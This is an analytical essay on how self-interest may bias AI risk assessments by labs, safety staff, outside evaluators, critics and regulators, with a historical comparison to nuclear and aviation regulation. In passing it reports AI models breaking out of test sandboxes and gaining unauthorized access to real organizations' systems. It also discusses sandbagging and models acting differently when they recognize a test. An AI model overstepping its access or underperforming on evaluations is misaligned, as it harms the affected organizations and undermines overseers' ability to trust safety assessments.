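Self-interest can distort a lab's assessment of its own model without anyone lying. By the time a lab assesses a finished model, it has paid for the training, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this competition may distort how labs weigh the costs and benefits of safety, although customers and the fear of regulation give them some profit motive to be careful.

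Other critics think that labs overstate how powerful and dangerous AI is. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that AI executives warn that their products might one day wipe out civilization, whereas tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, the executives' warnings distract from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and make it seem that only the makers can control the technology. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the executives' warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

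Warning that a model is dangerous may also help a lab commercially, by advertising the model's power to customers and investors and by encouraging rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) summarizes a cynical view of this kind, in which Anthropic spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then sold a version to the public while preparing to sell its shares.

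Kayser-Bril cites no private record of executives who disbelieved their own warnings. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. Their new company had a safety team before it had a product to advertise. In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus largely because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, though the warning could also be advertising.

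Both accusations could be correct if they concern different statements. A lab could overstate what AI will do in ten years and still understate the danger of the model it is releasing this week.

### Which errors to expect

Critics can find a motive for any rating after the fact, so accusations of bias are more useful when they predict in advance whether a lab will rate its model too high or too low. The likely direction of the error depends on the lab's audience and on what it is assessing.

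| Audience | What the lab is judging | Expected error | Refuting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors at a launch | What the new model can do | Too high | Outsiders who choose their own tests get equally good results |
| Regulators at a launch | The risk of catastrophe from the new model | Too low | Reviewers with the same evidence choose a lower rating as often as a higher one |
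| Lawmakers considering future rules | The danger of future AI | Too high | Comparable experts with no stake are equally worried |
| Lawmakers considering present harms | Harm to people who are not customers | Too low | Comparable experts with no stake rate the harm no higher |

A risk that hurts customers also hurts the lab, so the lab should judge it more accurately than a risk to outsiders. Interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, give this some support. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers dealt with risks to the product and the business before risks to society, such as job losses. They treated a danger as more urgent when it threatened the agent's performance or its adoption by users.

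However, IBM is not a frontier lab, and the interviews mainly covered which risks developers prioritized, not how large they thought each risk was. Developers may also leave job losses to others because engineers can do little about them.

### Where a release assessment leaves room for judgement

A lab begins by writing down which capabilities would require more protection. Under OpenAI's first framework, according to Häggström, staff graded models from low to critical on four kinds of capability, including cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The highest grade a model received became its overall rating. Anthropic's February 2026 policy moved away from fixed rules of this kind, putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgement, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of one of the company's system cards.

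Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that differ from those in the previous report in February. A lab may have a good reason to change a threshold, such as having learned more about the danger, or a bad one, such as its newest model being about to cross it. Outsiders usually see the change but not the reason for it.

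The lab chooses the tests, and its staff try to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). A model will look safer than it is if the staff give it poor tools or if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A lab wants a high score on a coding test that it will advertise, but has no commercial reason to want one on a test of weapons knowledge. An outsider could look for bias by comparing how many attempts and how much computing power the lab allowed on each test.

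Somebody must then interpret the results. In the August report, Anthropic based its misalignment rating on eight claims, for example that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, the company thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Small differences in such judgements multiply. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe requires a hidden flaw in the model (5%), the ability to act on it unnoticed (10%) and a failure of the safeguards (20%). The risk is

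0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If an equally reasonable assessor doubles each figure, the risk is 8 in 1,000. The three figures may also rise together, since a model that can hide a flaw can probably get past safeguards too.

Finally, people inside and outside the company review the assessment before or after its leaders approve it. Anthropic also had Claude review the August misalignment assessment, but Claude's opinion adds little because it was the model being assessed. METR's review of the same material was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information.

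### Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's next thresholds for biological weapons or automated research, and that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed about biology and tentatively about misalignment, but not about automated research.

The biological results were mixed. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But none of the plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was probably still some way off, but asked what result would have crossed it. A lab that does not specify this in advance can explain away almost any result. In September, Anthropic had acknowledged "some uncertainty" in its biological assessment of Fable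 5.1, which it released with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers the whole company in October, not the effect of Mythos 5.2, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic. But a more capable model is unlikely to slow the work down, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have declared the automated research threshold crossed.

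The misalignment rating depends heavily on how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Writing on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

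The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of all test runs, but never in the 43% where it recognizes the test. Its rate in the remaining runs is then 3% ÷ 0.57, or about 5%. If it recognized the test in 90% of runs, the rate in the rest would be 3% ÷ 0.10, or 30%. These figures are worst cases, not estimates, because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

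Anthropic settled all three of these questions in a way that allowed the release, one day before it began presenting its shares to investors. This is what the interest view predicts. But Mowshowitz, who had no obvious stake in the release, agreed with two of the three judgements. Anthropic also acknowledged, as cheema notes, that the model's awareness of tests affects how confident the company is in the model's safety.

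### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Capability scores also depend on choices about the test. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses a harness, which is software that presents the puzzles to the model and passes back its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also tested OpenAI's models with a "provider adapter", a setup tailored to them.

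| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special setup. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. Changing the setup raised the score by 29.7 points, whereas the improvement from the previous model on the standard setup was only 7.6 points.

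Both scores are correct. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with software that suits it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role in its title, since the harness only helps a model that can solve the puzzles.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score when it announced the model. OpenAI did not report a result on GDPval, its own test of economically useful work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, complained that enthusiasts had got to try the model early and sceptics had not. These choices fit the prediction that labs present capability favourably at launch, though the 99.9% score was accurate and ARC Prize had recorded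 it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also described the model as the company's most aligned. OpenAI had built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% when it ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI thus rated its own model high on capability and low on risk in the same announcement. But it also disclosed the 48% figure, which was embarrassing for a model it had already released.

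### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Forecasts leave more room for bias than test scores, since nobody can check them yet. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of US adults and Anthropic staff from August 2026. Among those who answered, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

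A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff and received 1,334 responses, which were not weighted. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers dropped the 12–21% who did so on each question. Staff had no such option but could skip questions. These differences could affect the size of the 52-point gap but probably do not explain it.

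Self-interest could explain much of the disagreement about future progress, because rapid progress would make Anthropic's shares more valuable. In the earlier model of a distorted report, the penalty for departing from the evidence is much smaller for a forecast than for a claim about present abilities, because anyone can try today's AI, while a forecast for 2030 won't damage anyone's credibility for years. Bias should therefore show up in forecasts first, so the agreement about present abilities is compatible with staff being biased.

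Selection would produce the same pattern of bold forecasts, because people who expect AI to stall are less likely to join a frontier lab. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. They would probably have made such forecasts before they owned any shares.

Staff also have experience that most adults lack. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a task by at least three quarters. Someone who has seen this may reasonably expect more of it, although a software company is an unusually easy place for AI to help.

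In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Staff who only wanted to promote the company would have had reason to play down that link. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, 44% of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39%. If knowledge explains the gap, it should keep shrinking as the public uses better AI.

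The survey cannot separate the three explanations, but a survey of engineers who use the same AI tools and own no stake in any AI company would help. Inside knowledge is probably part of the answer, since AI has already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is no longer an outlandish forecast.

### Weaker promises to pause

Labs have also changed what they promise to do if they rate a model as high-risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published an index of nine companies' safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development if their models reached specified danger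 thresholds.

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute has a stake in finding danger, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four companies did not answer its questionnaire, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral replied that the index penalizes companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own safety controls.

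The removal of a written promise is easier to verify than a grade. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed this among the company's failings, and that Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. Some changes in 2025 were less visible. According to Häggström, when OpenAI updated its framework that year, it listed sandbagging as a research subject rather than something it would test for.

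A lab has more to lose by keeping a promise to pause as its models approach the threshold, so self-interest would lead labs to abandon such promises at about that point. But an honest lab could have made the same change. The companies wrote their early thresholds when they knew less about how to measure these dangers, and a lab that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead.

Dropping the promise to stop development after a high risk rating could make a lab's assessments more accurate, because the lab then loses less by giving a high rating. Six months after Anthropic changed its policy, it raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The timing may be a coincidence, and an accurate rating protects people only if the company acts on it.

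Anthropic also met one of its new safety goals early, judging by a comparison it ran itself. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. It declared the goal complete on October 6, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

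### Bad news that labs published

AI labs have published some findings that could hurt them, including several of the most damaging of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

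The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and one of the incidents in them, from January, was a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company was open about what it found, but it began looking after a rival's disclosure and found the fourth case because outsiders were about to read the files. Self-interest may therefore affect how hard a lab looks for problems more than whether it reports them.

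On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not have concealed the incident, but it later published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

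Anthropic described the incidents differently to different audiences. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it told the public that they reflected poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a letter to Congress, it described incidents of this kind as the result of "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The more reassuring version went to the people who could regulate Anthropic, as one would expect if self-interest shaped its account. But the company's policy staff may simply have understood the incidents less well than its researchers did.

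Labs have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations that defend computer systems, because it could find and exploit serious software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In August it said it had no plan to release the more powerful Model 2, although it was not slowing development in general (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Both decisions probably cost it some sales. But a restricted release can also advertise a model's power, and Mowshowitz notes that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to keep a stronger model to itself.

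Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August is better evidence against the view that self-interest distorts assessments, because it is an assessment rather than a decision. The company said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", yet it chose the less flattering "low" three months before it sold shares to the public. However, the choice disadvantaged Anthropic fairly little, since the rating did not stop it from releasing its next models.

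## Safety teams and outside evaluators

The staff who helped Anthropic choose between "very low" and "low" were employed because AI may be dangerous, but many also owned shares whose value depended on AI's expected profits. Most people who evaluate AI models for a living have a similar conflict of interest.

### Paid to find danger, paid by the lab

A frightening discovery can bring a safety team more resources. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment. But a safety team also depends on the lab for those resources. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, later wrote that it had been "struggling for compute",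 according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team when he and his co-leader left in 2024.

Owning shares gives employees a second reason to play down risks. Anthropic's share sale on November 19, 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of the company would have held shares worth $15 million, and a warning that cut the share price by a tenth would have cost them $1.5 million.

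In the earlier model of a distorted report, the error depends on whether raising an alarm helps or hurts the assessor overall. For safety staff, that varies with what they are judging. A warning about AI in ten years supports the team's budget without delaying anything, while a high risk rating for next week's release could cost the company sales and annoy the colleagues who built the model. The table applies the same reasoning to three other groups.

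| Assessor | Will overrate | Will underrate | Refuting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside labs | The danger of future AI, and their own safeguards | The danger of the model about to launch | Former staff with no shares give the same ratings on the same evidence |
| Evaluators who need a lab's permission | The need for more testing | Faults that would embarrass that lab | They judge the lab's models as harshly as models that anyone can download and test |
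| Grant-funded researchers | The dangers their donors worry about | Other dangers | Equally expert researchers who need no grants rank the dangers the same way |
| Security firms that sell testing | The severity of flaws they find | Remedies they do not sell | Graders who do not know who found a flaw rate it just as severe |

### Coxon and Robinson resign

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

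Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not on a safety team. His job did not depend on anyone believing that AI was dangerous, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his alarm. He argued that the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on the companies, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

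The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a better test of the prediction for safety staff. He wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considered current models low-risk. This fits the prediction that safety staff will be alarmed about future AI and calm about current AI, although an honest person who expected much more capable models would say the same. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A safety leader who overrated his own team's work would be unlikely to say this two months before the company sold its shares.

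Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had led the work on safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". He said that OpenAI's practice of finding problems by trial and error and then improving its guardrails guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems do. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague who had worked on making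 aircraft or reactors safe.

If a stake in OpenAI had distorted Robinson's judgement, his assessments should have changed after he left. The passages Bot Mutiny quotes from his essay don't show whether they did, because they criticize the company's habits and not the ratings in his reports. He also explains that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, which is closer to the belief view. It would help to compare his original ratings with new ones he made of the same models, using the evidence he had at the time. Robinson has hired a PR firm, so he may hope to gain from the attention, though he says the decision to speak was his alone.

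OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The August pause supports the second claim, but the first is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July.

### Who stays behind

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. In his open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. This is rare first-hand testimony of bias motivated by attachment to the work rather than by money. But people who change their minds may exaggerate how biased they used to be.

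Bengio also has a role to protect. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build trustworthy AI and has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Researchers who took his advice would be well qualified to work there.

Departures can change a lab's assessments even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of a lab's 100 safety researchers put the chance of a disaster at 20% and the other 50 put it at 2%. The average is 11%. If 40 of the worried researchers leave, the average among the remaining 60 falls to

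(10 × 20% + 50 × 2%) / 60 = 5%

The lab's internal surveys would then show less worry even without new evidence about its models. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). One exit can also prompt another. Safety researcher Rosie Campbell decided to leave OpenAI after her close colleague Miles Brundage resigned and the company dissolved their team, according to Futurism.

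Departures could also have the opposite effect. The lab may hire new people who are just as worried, and a prominent resignation may make the remaining staff more willing to speak, as the two Anthropic employees did. The people who leave are also no more representative than those who stay. Those who leave because they think the danger is exaggerated seldom make the news, and not every public resignation is about catastrophe. Tech Brew (2026) described at least four prominent people leaving AI labs within a week in February, including Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

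### Evaluators who need permission

METR runs on donations, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models and internal evidence. Anthropic has been able to edit or veto some of METR's texts, and has redacted evidence from another. An evaluator that published something unfair, or merely unwelcome, could lose access to the next model. Working unpaid may not protect METR from bias, since even advisers on fixed fees in Moore's experiment leaned towards their clients.

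METR's record only partly fits the prediction. It agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings, but it also published criticism of the company's evidence, even though it needs the company's cooperation. METR may have agreed with the ratings because it was biased or because they were right. Comparing its drafts before and after Anthropic's edits would show what the edits changed, but not what the reviewers had already decided to leave out.

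British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so a lab cannot cut its budget, but the institute has relied on labs for access to models before release. That access let it test Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it still publicly disclosed the incident that followed.

AI labs sometimes fund the tests used to evaluate their own models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems and answers. Epoch withheld some so that it could test OpenAI's models on problems the company had not seen.

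People also move between labs and evaluators. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Someone in his position knows where to look for weaknesses, but may also have to judge the work of friends.

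### Grants and security firms

Donors who fund AI safety research mostly do so because they think AI is dangerous, which gives researchers a reason to agree. Some donors also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of such research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. His grantees may therefore have a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, even while they warn about AI in general.

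A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The superforecasters had no careers in AI safety to protect, so the gap fits the prediction. But the specialists also knew more about AI. They gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On this one question, both groups gave too low a probability, and the superforecasters were further off.

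The day before Anthropic's share sale, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led a public statement criticizing the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it. The center had an obvious interest in the attention, but the signatories include winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, few of whom are likely to need money from safety donors. Their worry is evidence against the idea that grants produce the alarm. The evidence would be stronger if the center had polled a random sample of such people, because those who disagreed with the statement did not sign it.

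Security firms have a more direct incentive to raise alarm, because they sell protection. That incentive is also likely to make them less enthusiastic about remedies that don't involve their products. Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, argued that slowing AI down would not address the core security concerns, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His argument fits this prediction, but many people with no security products to sell also oppose a slowdown.

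### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

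A break-in at a famous AI company is excellent advertising for a security startup, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. Each side's account of the severity suited its own interests. But their factual claims overlap considerably, and they may have been measuring different things. Anthropic listed what the intrusion exposed, while a tester also considers how far an attacker with the same access could have gone. A responsible tester who stops early will have taken very little, even if the flaw is serious.

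The dispute resembles the Texas lawsuit experiments, in which having a stake in the case distorted people's views of a fair settlement more than their predictions of the judge's award. Access logs could show which records the agents opened and which others they could have reached. An independent expert could then use the logs to rate the severity without knowing which company gave which explanation.

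A lab that decides what counts as permitted research can discourage outside evaluators from running tests it expects to fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for these evaluators, partly because such protection would let the public learn more than developers choose to disclose. But a lab also has a legitimate reason to keep strangers out of its customers' records.

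### Safety-washing

Critics call decisions or research safety-washing when people present them as serving safety but they mainly serve something else. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with his staff a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs. At about the same time, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, is somewhat suspicious of the company's caution. A pause in training could free computing power for paying customers, so a company short of chips gives up less by pausing.

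However, OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after its model escaped, and it did not claim that its subscription limit was a safety measure. It could also have had both motives. If safety was the main one, OpenAI should resume training once it fixes the security problems, whether or not it has more chips by then.

Research can mislead in a similar way. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general capability, and found that more capable models scored better on many of the tests. A lab could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. A model that makes fewer mistakes may really be safer, but higher scores on these tests are weak evidence of whether safety is keeping up with capability.

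A related criticism is that safety researchers choose the problems they enjoy. Many trained in machine learning, and they often conclude that the best way to make AI safe is more machine learning research. A long pause in AI development would take away much of that work. Labs also have reason to fund safety methods that improve their products. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

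Defenders of these researchers answer that people who only wanted interesting technical work could find it elsewhere, and that many entered the field because arguments about extinction had persuaded them. A method that helps the product is also more likely to be used. But researchers who are sincerely concerned can still be biased in choosing topics. Someone could check for this bias by comparing how often labs' safety teams study questions whose answers might justify delaying a release with how often similarly trained researchers who don't depend on a lab do.

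### The interests of critics and sceptics

People who doubt that AI is powerful or dangerous have roles to protect too. Gary Marcus is known largely for arguing that AI companies oversell their models, and he would lose some of his standing if the companies proved right. The interest view predicts that such sceptics will underrate the next generation of models. It would be wrong about them if their forecasts for specific dates turned out too high as often as too low. Groups like AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's essay, work on present harms such as discrimination and compete for attention and money with people who warn about extinction. The interest view predicts that these groups will overrate the harms they study and underrate more distant ones.

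The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he writes that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch", and that their surroundings distort their view of technical progress. Many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, which he thinks leads them to expect too much from AI that improves itself. This explanation attributes their alarm to their beliefs, and it would apply even to employees who owned no shares.

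Lambert has a stake too. He sells newsletter subscriptions and campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and which strict rules against extinction risk might limit. But he defended Coxon's sincerity when others were attacking it, even though this didn't help his side of the argument.

People can measure part of what Lambert and the labs disagree about. Lambert accepts that AI helps with AI research, but expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to limit the gains. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 fits either view, because it covers a single month. Later estimates should level off even as the models improve if Lambert is right, and keep climbing if the insiders are.

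## Regulators and government AI institutes

Government agencies can sometimes obtain evidence that labs keep from everyone else, so they seem well placed to judge between insiders and sceptics. But they also have mandates, budgets and reputations to protect.

The interest view predicts that an agency will understate an industry's risks if it must promote that industry, because it does well when the industry grows. It predicts that an agency will overstate the risks if the public blames it for accidents but seldom for delays. It also predicts that an agency with too few experts will mostly repeat the industry's numbers, including the errors. The first two predictions are wrong if comparable experts outside the agency give the same estimates, and the third is wrong if the agency regularly catches the industry's mistakes.

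### The accident study that stayed in the files

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident a large reactor might have. It estimated that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Experts guessed that each reactor had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in a billion chance per year of an accident dangerous to the public.

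A promoter had reason to publish such figures, because the industry wanted protection from lawsuits and a frightening worst case helped to justify it. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million.

In 1964, as Congress prepared to renew the act, the AEC had Brookhaven update the study. By then, utilities were planning much larger reactors. The team's worst case for a reactor with about six times the power was as many as 45,000 deaths, 13 times the earlier figure. The team wrote that the disaster area might be the size of Pennsylvania.

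The AEC did not publish the update. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress in 1965 that a major accident had become less likely but that its consequences could be worse than the 1957 study had estimated. He did not give the new figures. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

The AEC had a technical reason for holding back the figure, since the worst case assumed that every safeguard failed and Brookhaven could not calculate how likely that was. But the AEC had published the 1957 study even though it offered only guesses about probability. The difference was that utilities were now starting to order reactors in large numbers, so a frightening figure could reduce the industry's sales. The AEC seems to have told Congress truthfully which way the estimate had moved, but not by how much.

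The AEC's critics were not always right either. At hearings in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its assurances about emergency cooling, which floods an overheating reactor core with water. In large tests later in the decade, the cooling worked better than the official calculations had assumed.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. Many critics had argued that one body could not both promote and regulate an industry. President Nixon also wanted a separate regulator in order to license reactors faster after the Arab oil embargo.

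The new commission inherited a study that put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979 it withdrew its support for the study's summary, after outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2% chance of any such accident (400 ÷ 20,000). A regulator that still had to promote nuclear power might have found it harder to withdraw support, although even the new commission took more than three years.

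### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a better test of what happens when a regulator is short of expertise. Congress largely removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996. But the FAA delegated much of its safety work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees helped approve Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

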